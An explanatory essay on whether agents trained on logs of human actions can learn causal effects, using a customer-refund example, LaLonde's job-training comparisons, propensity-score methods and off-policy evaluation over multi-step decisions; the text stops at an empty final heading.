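# Can agents trained on logged human behaviour learn what their actions cause?

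## What a log records and what an agent needs to know

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions, such as clicking a button, approving a request or braking a car, to reach a goal. One cheap way to train such a program is to give it records of people doing the same work. Hospitals, shops and carmakers already hold plenty of these records, and researchers have begun to make them from video where none exist. In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) used a model to infer what people did between each pair of consecutive screens in internet videos of computer use. This produced more than 53,000 sequences of screens and actions for training computer-using agents. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) describes a similar pipeline for screen-recorded software tutorials.

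A log records what people did and what happened next. An agent needs to know what will happen if it acts, which can be different because people's reasons for acting may also affect the outcome. For example, doctors tend to give the strongest drug to the sickest patients, who also tend to do worst. The drug is therefore associated with bad outcomes in the hospital's records, even if it helps everyone who takes it.

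Economists and statisticians met this problem long before machine-learning researchers did. Since 1986 they have put their methods to a hard test by using survey records to try to reproduce the result of a randomised job-training experiment. They and machine-learning researchers use different words for many of the same things, so we first define some terms.

A *log* (or set of logged trajectories) is a record, in order, of situations, the actions people took in them, and what followed. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy that the people in a log followed, whether or not anyone wrote it down, is called the *behaviour policy*, and it is usually unknown.

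There are two main ways to train an agent on a log. *Imitation learning* trains the agent to choose the actions that people chose. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the agent to predict which action a person took in a given situation. *Offline reinforcement learning* uses a fixed log to train the agent to get good outcomes, without letting it act during training. This avoids trial and error in the real environment, which may be costly, slow or unsafe (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026, *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*).

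### A refund desk

Suppose a company has a log of 1,000 customers who complained. Half were angry and half were calm. Staff gave refunds to 80% of the angry customers and 20% of the calm ones, and the company later noted who stayed.

| Mood | Refund | Customers | Stayed | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | Yes | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Angry | No | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Calm | Yes | 100 | 90 | 90% |
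| Calm | No | 400 | 320 | 80% |

Of the 500 customers who got a refund, 290 (58%) stayed, compared with 360 (72%) of the 500 who got none. Retention was therefore 14 percentage points lower among refunded customers. But in the table's rows, a refund adds 10 points among both angry and calm customers. The overall comparison comes out negative because most refunds went to angry customers, who were already more likely to leave.

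An agent that relied on the overall comparison would wrongly conclude that refunds make customers less likely to stay, and would stop giving them. It would then do worse than the staff it learned from. The staff, who gave refunds inconsistently, kept 650 customers out of 1,000. Never refunding would have kept 600, and always refunding would have kept 700. These figures don't account for what refunds cost.

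### The outcome that nobody saw

Potential outcomes, which Imbens and Xu (2025) set out in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, their review of the job-training debate, are the usual way to state precisely what went wrong. Each customer has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what the customer would do with a refund, and Y(0) is what they would do without one. The effect of the refund on that customer is Y(1) − Y(0). No log can contain this difference for any customer, because each customer either got a refund or did not.

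Averages are easier to get at. A common target is the average *effect on those treated*, here the customers who actually received refunds. Writing W = 1 for a customer with a refund and E for an average, it is

E[Y(1) | W = 1] − E[Y(0) | W = 1].

The log gives the left-hand term, 58%, which is the share of these customers who stayed. The right-hand term is the share of the same 500 people who would have stayed without refunds. That would have been 160 of the 400 angry customers and 80 of the 100 calm ones, or 48% overall. The effect of the refunds is therefore 58 − 48 = +10 percentage points.

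The naive comparison uses 72% where it should use 48%, because it treats customers who got no refund, most of whom were calm, as a stand-in for refunded customers, most of whom were angry. This lowers the estimate by 24 points, from 10 to the −14 in the log.

In this example, a refund adds the same 10 points in both moods, so the effect on those treated is also the effect on everyone. The two effects can differ in other cases. Imbens and Xu note that in the job-training case it makes little sense to ask what the programme would have done for people with stable jobs and high earnings. But an agent often needs to know the effect on people who were not treated. If it plans to offer refunds to people the staff turned away, an estimate for the people the staff chose may not apply to them.

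### Seeing a refund and giving one

Mood is a *confounder* in this log because it influences both the action taken and the outcome. To separate its influence from the refund's, researchers write *do(action)* for an action that someone sets from outside, regardless of the circumstances that would normally lead to it. The *interventional effect* is the change in the outcome when the action is set this way. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes observing an action as "seeing" and setting it as "doing".

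P(stay | refund) is the share of customers who stayed among those whom the staff chose to refund. P(stay | do(refund)) is the share who would stay if everyone got a refund regardless of mood. Both can be computed from the table:

- P(stay | refund) = 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%
- P(stay | do(refund)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

The two lines use the same retention rates with different weights. Among customers whom the staff refunded, 80% were angry, so *seeing* a refund is evidence of anger. Among all customers, 50% were angry, and giving everyone a refund would not change that. For customers without a refund, the same calculation gives a retention rate of 72% for seeing no refund and 60% for withholding refunds from everyone. Refunds therefore raise retention by 70 − 60 = 10 points, which is the correct answer.

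Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) illustrate the point with a garden sprinkler in their survey *Causal Machine Learning*. A farmer who finds the sprinkler on can infer something about the season, because the farmer runs it more in some seasons than in others. But the farmer learns nothing about the season by switching it on by hand.

In general, if x stands for the recorded features of a case, a for the action and y for the outcome, the calculation is

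P(y | do(a)) = Σₓ P(y | a, x) P(x),

whereas ordinary conditioning uses P(x | a) in place of P(x). The name for this is *adjustment*: compare like with like, then average over the whole population. It gives the right answer only under certain conditions, and much of the later argument turns on two of them.

*Unconfoundedness* is the assumption that, among cases alike in everything recorded, the action was as good as randomly assigned. At the refund desk, this means that nothing unrecorded about an angry customer affected both whether the staff gave a refund and whether the customer stayed. If the staff favoured angry customers they thought they could still win back, the assumption fails, and the 50% in the table makes refunds look more effective than they are.

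*Overlap* means that there are comparable cases in which the other action was taken. It holds here because the staff were inconsistent. They turned down 100 angry customers and refunded 100 calm ones, and without those 200 people there would be nothing to compare. The *propensity score*, the probability that a case with given recorded features received the action, is a convenient way to check for overlap. It is 0.8 for angry customers and 0.2 for calm ones. A score of exactly 0 or 1 means that the log contains only one of the two actions for cases of that kind.

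People who follow their own rules strictly leave logs without overlap. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a clinic with two treatments, where a patient's age, on a scale from 0 to 1, determines both which treatment they get and whether they recover. Doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients recover under treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if it is below a slightly lower cut-off, say 0.3. Treatment 0 is therefore better, since it would cure 40% of all patients while treatment 1 would cure 30%. But the log shows a 37.5% recovery rate for treatment 1 and no recoveries for treatment 0, because everyone who got treatment 0 was too old to recover under either treatment.

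In the clinic example, a privacy rule hides the patients' ages from the agent, but revealing them would not help much, because no patient in the oldest fifth received treatment 1 and no younger patient received treatment 0. An analyst could estimate the missing outcomes only by assuming something about how recovery varies with age, and could not check that assumption against the log.

### If nobody wrote down the mood

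Without the mood column, the refund log shows 500 refunds, with 290 customers retained, and 500 refusals, with 360 retained. Two different companies could have produced these figures. One is the company described above, where refunds help. At the other, customers' moods make no difference, staff decide on refunds by tossing a coin, and refunds cause 14 more customers in every 100 to leave, perhaps because they take a refund as an admission that the product is bad. The two companies have identical logs, but always refunding is the best policy at the first and the worst at the second.

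Yu (2026) proves the general result in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, using an even simpler pair of worlds. The demonstrator sees a fair coin come up 0 or 1 and always picks the matching action, but the log doesn't record the coin. In the first world the outcome equals the action, while in the second it equals the coin and the action has no effect. In both worlds, half of the log consists of action 0 with outcome 0, and the other half of action 1 with outcome 1. But if someone sets the action to 1, the outcome is always 1 in the first world and is 1 only half of the time in the second.

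More data of the same kind does not help. The standard error of the estimate falls from about 3 points with 1,000 customers to about 0.1 with a million, but the estimate is still −14 points, so the analyst only becomes more confident in the wrong number. A bigger model does not help either, because the two companies' logs contain no difference for it to find. Causal researchers say that such an effect is not *identifiable*.

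A log doesn't show what is missing from it. Analysts can check overlap in the data, but they can't directly test the assumption of unconfoundedness, as Imbens and Xu stress. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) makes the same point about offline reinforcement learning and adds that the assumption often fails in practice. According to *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020), researchers often leave this assumption unstated in *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating from a log how well a different policy would have done.

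A log may omit even ordinary facts. Liao and colleagues mention drivers who brake because of road or weather conditions that the car's log does not include. The same conditions make accidents more likely, so a learner may associate braking with crashes. Separating an action's effects from those of unrecorded conditions requires something from outside the log, such as knowledge of how the drivers or the refund staff made their decisions, or some actions chosen at random.

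### Predicting the person and predicting the consequence

Predicting what a person will do next, P(action | situation), is easy to confuse with predicting what an action will cause, P(outcome | situation, do(action)).

A model can perfectly predict how often staff give refunds, 80% of the time for angry customers and 20% for calm ones, and still contain no information about whether refunds work. If refunds had driven away both angry and calm customers and the staff had kept giving them at the same rates, the model would be exactly the same. Learning this model also requires no assumption about confounders, because the log records the staff's decisions, which are what the model predicts.

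This is why imitation can look much easier than offline reinforcement learning. At the refund desk, an agent that does what the staff did in each mood keeps 65% of customers, as they did. That beats the 60% kept by the agent that misread the log and stopped refunding, but falls short of the 70% that was possible. Nothing in its training pushes the copying agent towards 70%, so whether copying is good enough depends on how good the staff were.

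The confusion is harder to spot in systems that predict outcomes as well as actions, because predicting outcomes looks like foresight. Yu studies *world-action models*, used for example in robotics, which predict a future, such as the next few seconds of video, and then infer which action goes with it. Yu proves that, with ideal training on the same demonstrations, such a model ends up with the same policy as one that copies the actions directly.

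In the refund log, for example, 48% of angry customers stayed, and five in six of those had a refund; 52% left, and ten in thirteen of those had a refund. A model that draws a future at these rates, and then draws the action that went with it, gives a refund 0.48 × 5/6 + 0.52 × 10/13 = 80% of the time, just as the staff did. Predicting the future may still make training easier, as Yu grants, but it does not by itself identify which action leads to the better future. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed a similar problem in sequence models used as agents, including language models, which can wrongly treat their own actions as evidence about the world.

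Yu proposes scoring the two abilities separately. A good match with the demonstrators' actions is evidence only of imitation. To test knowledge of effects, a tester should hold the situation fixed, ask the model what would happen under each of several actions, and see whether using those predictions to choose an action leads to better results. At the refund desk, the tester would ask the model to predict retention for the same angry customer with and without a refund, then check the predictions against outcomes for customers whose refunds were assigned by coin toss.

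## The job-training experiment that tested observational methods

A model's predictions can be checked against the results of a randomised experiment. In the 1970s the managers of an American jobs programme ran one, choosing at random which of several thousand people would get a place. Economists have used the results ever since to test methods that work from ordinary records.

The National Supported Work Demonstration gave temporary jobs to people whom employers seldom hired: women who had long been on welfare, former drug addicts, former prisoners and young school dropouts. *The Women of the National Supported Work Demonstration* (Calónico and Smith, 2015) reports that applicants had to be out of work and to have held a regular job for no more than three of the previous six months. The women also had to have received welfare for 30 of the previous 36 months and to have no child under six.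 Participants worked in small crews, some at a petrol station or a printing shop, and their supervisors gradually raised standards until they resembled those of an ordinary job. Participants had to leave after at most 18 months, whether or not they had found other work.

Many clinicians believed that a job helps former addicts stay off drugs, apparently because those who found work relapsed less often. But *The Impact of Supported Work On Ex-Addicts* (Dickinson and Maynard, 1981) pointed out that people who are more committed to changing their lives may also be more likely to find work. Commitment would then be a confounder, like the customer's mood at the refund desk. To avoid this problem, the evaluators randomly divided 6,616 eligible applicants at ten sites into two groups of about equal size and offered jobs to only one group.

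The Institute for Research on Poverty's *Supported Work* (1982) reports that, of the four groups, the women on welfare gained the most, followed by the former addicts and then the former prisoners, while the young dropouts gained little overall.

The two benchmarks that later researchers tried to reproduce come from LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*. The calculation needs no statistical model, because random assignment had made the groups alike. In the year before the programme, for example, the women who got a place had earned $393 on average and the women in the control group $395. Afterwards, in 1982 dollars:

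| | Year | Trainees | Controls | Benchmark | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1978 | $5,976 | $5,090 | $886 | $476 |
| Women | 1979 | $4,670 | $3,819 | $851 | $307 |

These targets are rough because LaLonde had usable earnings records for only 722 of the men and about 1,200 of the women. The standard errors imply a 95% range of about −$50 to $1,800 around the men's estimate of $886, so a method that misses that estimate by a few hundred dollars has not clearly failed.

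### Replacing the control group

LaLonde asked what an economist would have concluded if nobody had run the experiment. The procedure had five steps:

1. Keep the trainees and their earnings.
2. Put the experimental controls aside.
3. Replace them with people from national surveys who had not been in the experiment.
4. Estimate the programme's effect with the methods that economists then used for such programmes.
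5. Compare each estimate with the benchmark.

The replacements came from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), which follows the same households from year to year, and from the Current Population Survey (CPS), matched to Social Security earnings records. They differed greatly from the trainees. In 1975 the male trainees earned about $3,000 on average, compared with about $14,000 for the CPS men and $19,000 for the PSID men. Imbens and Xu report that 17% of the trainees were married, compared with 71% of the CPS men and 87% of the PSID men.

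So LaLonde also built smaller groups that looked more like the trainees. PSID-2 includes only the men from the full PSID group (PSID-1) who were out of work in the spring of 1976, and PSID-3 includes only the men in PSID-2 who had also been out of work in the spring of 1975. CPS-2 includes only the CPS men who were out of work in March 1976, and CPS-3 includes only the men in CPS-2 whose 1975 income was below the poverty line. This closed most of the earnings gap. The PSID-3 men had earned $2,611 in 1975 and the CPS-3 men $2,729. But the groups were now small, with 128 men in PSID-3 compared with nearly 2,500 in PSID-1.

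### Forty-two estimates of one effect

LaLonde applied seven regression methods to each of the six groups of men. The simplest takes the raw difference in 1978 earnings, and another adjusts that difference for age, schooling and race. Two methods compare the growth in earnings from 1975 to 1978, with and without an adjustment for age. This approach, called *difference-in-differences*, cancels any fixed advantage one group has over the other. Two more compare 1978 earnings while holding 1975 earnings constant, with and without the adjustment for age, schooling and race. The last adjusts for everything on record, including marital status and whether the person had a job in 1976.

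| Method | Controls | PSID-1 | PSID-2 | PSID-3 | CPS-1 | CPS-2 | CPS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 886 | −15,578 | −4,020 | 697 | −8,870 | −4,095 | −1,300 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling, race | 798 | −8,067 | −3,482 | −509 | −4,416 | −1,675 | 224 |
| Growth | 847 | 425 | 484 | 242 | 1,714 | 226 | −1,637 |
| Growth, adjusted for age | 856 | −749 | −650 | −1,325 | 195 | −488 | −1,388 |
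| Same 1975 earnings | 897 | −2,380 | −1,364 | 629 | −1,543 | −1,850 | −1,396 |
| Same 1975 earnings, plus age, schooling, race | 802 | −2,119 | −1,694 | −552 | −1,102 | −782 | 17 |
| Everything on record | 662 | −1,228 | −792 | 397 | −805 | −319 | 1,466 |

With the experimental controls, all seven methods give similar estimates, between $662 and $897. With the survey groups, the 42 estimates range from −$15,578 to $1,714, and 30 are negative. An economist relying on any of those 30 would have concluded that the programme lowered men's earnings, when it had raised them. Only five of the 42 are within $500 of the benchmark, and three of those five use the 128 men of PSID-3.

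The error has the same source as the one at the refund desk, because the programme took people with poor prospects. Adjusting for age, schooling and race removes only about half of the gap between the trainees and the PSID-1 men. Adjusting for past earnings as well removes much more, but the remaining gap is still larger than the effect the economist is trying to measure. Even in the bottom row, where the methods use everything on record, the programme seems to lower men's earnings by $1,228 a year or raise them by $1,466, depending on the comparison group.

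For women, LaLonde used eight comparison groups and got estimates from −$3,363 to $3,578. Most were positive and too high, whereas most of the estimates for men were too low. An economist therefore could not have measured the error for one sex and used it to correct the estimates for the other.

Apart from the growth comparisons, these methods rely on unconfoundedness. LaLonde also tried *selection models*, which are meant to allow for unrecorded differences between participants and non-participants. The version proposed by the economist James Heckman first predicts who joins the programme from recorded characteristics. It then uses that prediction to estimate how far participants' unrecorded traits raise or lower their earnings, and adds this estimate to the earnings regression as another variable. To separate the effect of these traits from that of the programme, the analyst needs a variable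 that affects whether people join but does not directly affect earnings. Without one, the result depends entirely on assuming that the unrecorded traits follow a bell curve.

With the two large survey groups, the selection models gave estimates between −$1,333 and $213 for men and between $439 and $1,747 for women. These were usually closer to the benchmarks than estimates from the regressions that used all the recorded variables, but the range was still wide. The test was also not very fair to the method. Calónico and Smith object that the variables LaLonde relied on, such as marital status and number of children, could easily affect earnings directly. They add that the two-step method goes wrong when trainees make up a far larger share of the sample than of the general population, unless the analyst corrects for this, which LaLonde did not do.

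### Picking the right estimate without the answer

A wide range of estimates would matter less if economists could tell which ones to trust. Many would have accepted a method only if it found no gap between the groups' 1975 earnings, which the programme could not have changed. This check rules out the worst of the men's estimates, including the −$15,578, but also some that were right by chance. One regression for women gave $870, only $19 from the benchmark, but it also found a gap of about $1,500 in 1975 earnings. An economist would have been right to distrust it, since its errors had cancelled out.

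A more serious problem is that wrong estimates can look credible. One group of PSID women, all on welfare in 1975 and out of work in 1976, closely resembled the trainees in schooling, race and 1975 earnings. The seven methods gave similar estimates for this group, between $2,915 and $3,145, but all were more than $2,000 too high. LaLonde saw no way for a researcher who did not know which data came from the experiment to choose between these estimates and the correct ones.

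Calónico and Smith later identified a likely flaw in this group. The evaluators began assigning women to the programme in January 1976, so when LaLonde chose survey women who were out of work that year, he was selecting partly on the outcome. Women who stayed out of work in 1976 probably went on to earn less than the trainees would have earned without the programme, which would make the programme look better than it was. An economist could not have found this flaw by checking the 1975 earnings, only by considering how the group was selected.

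### What a within-study comparison measures

Researchers now call this design a *within-study comparison*, or a design replication study (Wong and Steiner, 2018, *Designs of Empirical Evaluations of Nonexperimental Methods in Field Settings*). It measures bias by subtraction, as Glazerman, Levy and Myers (2003), in *Nonexperimental versus Experimental Estimates of Earnings Impacts*, set out:

bias = nonexperimental estimate − benchmark

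= (trainees − adjusted comparison group) − (trainees − controls)

= controls − adjusted comparison group.

The trainees' earnings appear in both the experimental and the observational estimate, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other to find the bias. For the raw comparison with the PSID-1 men, the bias is the controls' average earnings of $5,090 minus the men's $21,542, or about −$16,500. The test therefore measures only how well each method estimates, from other people's records, what the trainees would have earned on average without the programme. The controls' average earnings are the benchmark.

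Subtracting the benchmark from an observational estimate gives only an estimate of the bias, because chance affects both numbers. The bottom-row estimate for PSID-3, $397, differs from the benchmark by $489, but its standard error is $1,103, so it is compatible with the benchmark, with no effect and with a sizeable loss of earnings. *Assessing Correspondence Between Experimental and Nonexperimental Estimates in Within-Study Comparisons* (Steiner and Wong, 2018) describes choosing a criterion for agreement as a common difficulty in such studies.

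A within-study comparison also tests a method on only one programme and one set of records. Smith (2000) notes in *A Critical Survey of Empirical Methods for Evaluating Active Labor Market Policies* that LaLonde's survey members lived in different labour markets from the trainees, had their earnings measured differently, and in some cases may not have been eligible for the programme. The bias combines the effects of these differences with those of people's unrecorded reasons for joining, and the subtraction cannot separate them.

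Later comparisons suggest that the surveys made the task unusually hard. Glazerman and colleagues collected 1,150 estimates of bias from 12 within-study comparisons of job and welfare programmes, four of which used the Supported Work data. The average error was more than $2,000 a year when the comparison group came from a national dataset, and under $900 when it came from the same labour market or consisted of the controls from another experiment. Glazerman and colleagues note that even an error of $800 could have reversed the conclusion about Job Corps, a large federal training programme.

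The economists Dehejia and Wahba later came close to the experimental benchmark for a subset of the men, using techniques that LaLonde had not tried. Better records may matter as much as new techniques. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (2026), a study of workforce training, re-estimates LaLonde's regression with a comparison sample drawn from a tenth of the US population, and again finds that such regressions do not reliably reproduce experimental results. The study's own machine-learning estimator, which adjusts for many more variables, has a low error.

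The dataset is now so well known that it is harder to use as a test. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) tested an AI agent for data analysis on LaLonde's design. Because the underlying model might have memorised the published answer, the paper also tested the agent on a disguised copy, with the data resampled, the columns renamed and the trainees' earnings shifted so that reciting the published figure would be wrong. Human analysts also know that figure, and can keep adjusting a method until it produces it.

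### From trainees to agents

An agent that learns from a log can be tested the same way. Joining the programme corresponds to an action, and earnings to the outcome. The trainees' records and the surveys together correspond to the log, since they cover both people who joined the programme and people who did not. The experiment corresponds to letting the agent act, or to choosing some actions at random.

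If the refund desk decided refunds by coin toss for a month, the results would provide a benchmark, and they would show that the overall comparison in the ordinary log has a bias of −24 points. The company could test a whole policy in the same way, by subtracting the retention the agent achieves from the retention it had expected based on the log.

But the job-training results can only partly predict how well these methods would work for agents, because the programme was a single yes-or-no action, which makes its effect much easier to estimate. An agent filling in forms or driving a car takes many actions in a row, and each one changes the situation in which it takes the next. The people in the log may have had new unrecorded reasons for their choices at every step. Overlap is also much harder to get, since two options at each of 20 steps make more than a million possible sequences, and even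 a large log will lack most of them.

In another respect, LaLonde set a harder test than most agents face. The trainees and the survey members came from separate populations and data sources. A log from one refund desk would include both customers who got refunds and customers who did not. Both groups would have dealt with the same staff in the same period, and the company would have recorded their outcomes in the same way, so the mismatches that Smith lists would mostly be absent.

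That does not guarantee a smaller bias. Most of the survey members had never applied to the programme, so nobody had assessed and rejected them. At the refund desk, staff listened to each customer before deciding, and may have acted on a tone of voice that the log does not contain. Unrecorded reasons could therefore matter more in a shared log than they did in the surveys. The dollar errors in the job-training studies can't be used to estimate how much more, so a company would have to run the comparison on its own log to find out.

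## Reweighting logged choices, for one decision and for many

The refund desk's log records only each customer's mood, so a table with four rows is enough to compare similar cases. With twenty yes-or-no facts about each customer, the table would need about two million rows, nearly all empty. The propensity score avoids this by replacing the facts with one number. In 1983 the statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved that if unconfoundedness holds among cases alike in every recorded feature, it also holds among cases with the same propensity score.

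Suppose staff refund 80% of angry new customers and 80% of calm customers whose product arrived broken. The two groups have little in common, but because they have the same chance of a refund, they appear in the same proportions among refunded customers as among refused ones. If the refunded customers stay more often, the mix of the two groups can't be the reason.

### Finding the survey men who resembled the trainees

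Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, applied this idea to LaLonde's data. They used the 185 male trainees whose 1974 earnings were known, for whom the experimental benchmark is $1,794 rather than $886. Their method had four steps:

1. Estimate each man's propensity score, here the probability that he was a trainee rather than a survey member, from his age, schooling, race, marital status and past earnings.
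2. Sort the men into bands by score, and check that the trainees and survey men in each band have similar recorded features. If they don't, add squares and combinations of the features to the model and try again.
3. Discard the survey men whose scores fall outside the trainees' range.
4. Compare 1978 earnings, by stratifying or by matching. *Stratifying* means taking the difference in average earnings within each band, then averaging these differences in proportion to the number of trainees in each band. *Matching* means pairing each trainee with the survey man whose score is closest, using the same man more than once if necessary.

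The third step removed 1,333 of the 2,490 PSID men and 12,611 of the 15,992 CPS men. The estimates were as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

| Comparison group | Raw difference | Regression | Stratified | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSID | −$15,205 (1,154) | $731 (886) | $1,608 (1,571) | $1,691 (2,209) |
| CPS | −$8,498 (712) | $972 (550) | $1,713 (1,115) | $1,582 (1,069) |

All four stratified and matched estimates are within about $200 of the benchmark. But the standard errors are so large that some of this closeness must be luck. The matched PSID estimate, for example, has a 95% range of about −$2,600 to $6,000.

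The range is wide because very few survey men resembled the trainees. More than half of the trainees (98) had scores above 0.8 in the PSID comparison, but only seven PSID men did. Matching therefore reused many of the same men, and just 56 PSID men were matched to all 185 trainees. The CPS provided 119 different matches, which is one reason its matched estimate is more precise.

Dehejia and Wahba found that their estimates did not improve when they started from LaLonde's smaller groups of men who were out of work or poor. Estimates from these groups ranged from $587 to $2,321. Selecting on one characteristic can exclude men who are good matches overall. The estimate also depends on how the score is used. When Dehejia and Wahba simply added the score and its square to a regression, the PSID estimate was only $294.

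Imbens and Xu conclude that when overlap is poor, as it is here, discarding unsuitable cases often matters more than the choice of estimation method. Discarding cases also reduces precision less than one might expect, because the variance of a difference between two averages is proportional to 1/N₁ + 1/N₀, where N₁ and N₀ are the group sizes. Since there are only 185 trainees, cutting some 16,000 CPS men to the 185 most suitable would raise the standard error by about 40%.

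### Weighting, and using weights to correct a model

Instead of grouping or pairing cases, an analyst can keep them all and count some more than others. *Inverse propensity weighting* divides each outcome by the probability of the action that the case received. If e(x) is the propensity score, W is 1 for a refund and 0 otherwise, and Y is 1 if the customer stayed, the estimated retention rates are

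- if everyone gets a refund: (1/n) Σ W Y / e(x)
- if nobody does: (1/n) Σ (1 − W) Y / (1 − e(x)).

At the refund desk, each refunded angry customer counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 customers and each refunded calm one as 1/0.2 = 5. The 200 angry and 90 calm customers who stayed after a refund therefore count as 250 + 450 = 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. The same calculation for customers without refunds gives 60%, so the estimated effect of a refund is 10 percentage points, which is correct.

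To estimate the effect on those treated, the analyst keeps a weight of 1 for each refunded customer and gives each of the others a weight of e(x)/(1 − e(x)), which is 4 for angry customers and 0.25 for calm ones. The 40 angry and 320 calm customers who stayed without refunds then count as 160 + 80 = 240 out of 500, or 48%, as in the earlier calculation.

Weighting becomes unreliable when the probability of a logged choice is close to zero. If staff refunded only 1% of a certain kind of customer, each refunded customer of that kind would count as 100, and a single unusual case could change the result.

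The *doubly robust* estimator combines the weights with a model m(x) that predicts the outcome. For retention when everyone gets a refund, it is

(1/n) Σ [ m(x) + (W / e(x)) × (Y − m(x)) ].

The first term is the model's prediction for each customer. The second uses the refunded customers to estimate how wrong the predictions are, and weights them so that they represent everyone. The estimate is right on average if either the outcome model or the propensity model is right, as the refund desk illustrates:

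- **Wrong outcome model, right propensities.** Suppose the model ignores mood and predicts 58% for everyone. It is 8 points too high for angry customers and 32 too low for calm ones. Each mood makes up half of the weighted sample, so the average correction is (−8 + 32)/2 = +12 points, giving 70%.
- **Right outcome model, wrong propensities.** If the model correctly predicts 50% for angry customers and 90% for calm ones, its average prediction is 70%. Its errors average zero within each mood, so the correction is zero whatever the weights.
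- **Both wrong.** If the model predicts 58% for everyone and the analyst also assumes that every customer had a 50% chance of a refund, the errors cancel in the wrong proportions and the estimate stays at 58%.

Imbens and Xu report that methodologists now generally prefer such combined methods to either part alone. None of these methods corrects for reasons for a choice that are missing from the log.

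### When the agent makes twenty decisions

Suppose the company now wants an agent to handle a whole complaint, choosing between two replies at each of 20 messages. Off-policy evaluation extends the same weights to such sequences. The *target policy* π is the one the company wants to evaluate, and b is the staff's behaviour policy. If hₜ is everything recorded before the action aₜ, the weight of a logged conversation with H steps is

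w = [π(a₁ | h₁) / b(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [π(a_H | h_H) / b(a_H | h_H)].

The probability of a whole conversation also depends on how the customer responds to each message. But if unconfoundedness holds at every step, the probabilities of those responses are the same under both policies and cancel, so the evaluator doesn't need a model of customers. Multiplying each conversation's outcome by its weight and averaging the results gives the *importance sampling* estimate. With one step and a policy that always refunds, this is the same as inverse propensity weighting.

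Reweighting is harder over many decisions because the weights multiply. Suppose the target policy always picks one reply at each step, and staff picked that reply half the time. A conversation's weight doubles each time the staff's choice matches and drops to zero at the first mismatch. After 20 steps, only about one conversation in 2²⁰, or roughly a million, still matches, and it counts as a million conversations. A log of a million conversations has a 39% chance of containing no match, in which case the estimate is zero whatever the policy's true value.

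*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through a small example of this kind, in which the target policy decides when to replace an engine and the behaviour policy chooses by coin toss. Of twelve logged trajectories with four decisions each, only one matched the target policy at every decision. That trajectory had a weight of 16, which gave an estimate of 2.97 for a policy whose true value was 2.05. The variance of the weights rises from 3 with two decisions per trajectory to 1,023 with ten.

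Reweighting works better if the target policy stays close to what people did. If staff had picked the policy's reply 90% of the time, 12% of conversations would still match after 20 steps, but only 0.5% after 50. Jiang and Xie (2025) give the general rule in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. If no single-step ratio exceeds C, the data needed for a given accuracy can grow like C to the power H, where H is the number of steps. The amount of data stays manageable only if C is close to 1, and the more steps there are, the closer it must be. This rules out most policies that would greatly improve on the staff.

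### Ways to avoid multiplying so many ratios

*Per-decision* weighting multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions can't affect an earlier reward. It reduces variance without adding bias, but it doesn't help if the only outcome comes at the end, such as whether the customer stays.

*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. This adds some bias in small samples but usually reduces the variance a great deal. It still needs some trajectories to match. In the engine example, the weighted estimate was 2.22, the outcome of the one matching trajectory. With ten decisions, 21 of 40 simulated logs contained too few matches to produce an estimate.

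*Fitted Q evaluation* replaces the weights with a model of how good each action is, and works backwards. For the last message, the model predicts retention from the situation and the reply. For the message before it, the model predicts the value of the next situation, assuming that the target policy takes over from there:

q(s, a) ≈ average of [reward + q(s′, π)],

where s is the situation, s′ is the next one, and q(s′, π) averages over the replies the target policy might choose. The evaluator repeats this back to the first message. No logged conversation has to match all the way through, because the method can in effect join the start of one conversation to the end of another.

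Jiang and Xie show the advantage with an extreme case that has two actions and a situation that never changes. A fairly small log is enough to learn each action's reward, and so to evaluate any policy, but the variance of trajectory weights still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

However, the situation must include everything in the past that matters. If it leaves out the two apologies the customer has already received, the method joins conversations that should be kept separate. The model must also be flexible enough, and Jiang and Xie explain that being able to represent the correct final answer is often not enough. The usual guarantee for fitted Q evaluation requires the model to be able to represent the target of every regression, a condition called *Bellman completeness*.

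The doubly robust estimator also has a version for sequences. Working backwards, it estimates the value from each step as

Vₜ = q(sₜ, π) + ρₜ × (rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − q(sₜ, aₜ)),

where rₜ is the reward and ρₜ is the ratio for that step alone. An accurate model leaves only small errors for the ratios to multiply, which reduces the variance. But the ratios still accumulate through Vₜ₊₁, so a long sequence can make even small errors large.

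Another approach, *marginalised* importance sampling, asks how much more often the target policy would reach a given situation at a given step, regardless of the route. The survey compares the variance of these weights with that of ordinary trajectory weights in a simulated programme of home visits to families:

| Steps | Variance of trajectory weights | Variance of situation weights |
|---|---|---|
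| 4 | 2.8 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 14.4 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 256 | 1.27 |
| 32 | 73,000 | 2.92 |
| 64 | 5.8 billion | 6.28 |

These variances are exact, calculated from the simulation's rules. The survey's estimate of the variance of the trajectory weights, based on 100,000 simulated episodes, was lower for 64 steps than for 32, because the trajectories with enormous weights were too rare to appear. An evaluator who looks only at the weights in a log may therefore see no sign that the true variance is so high.

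### How accurate the estimates are

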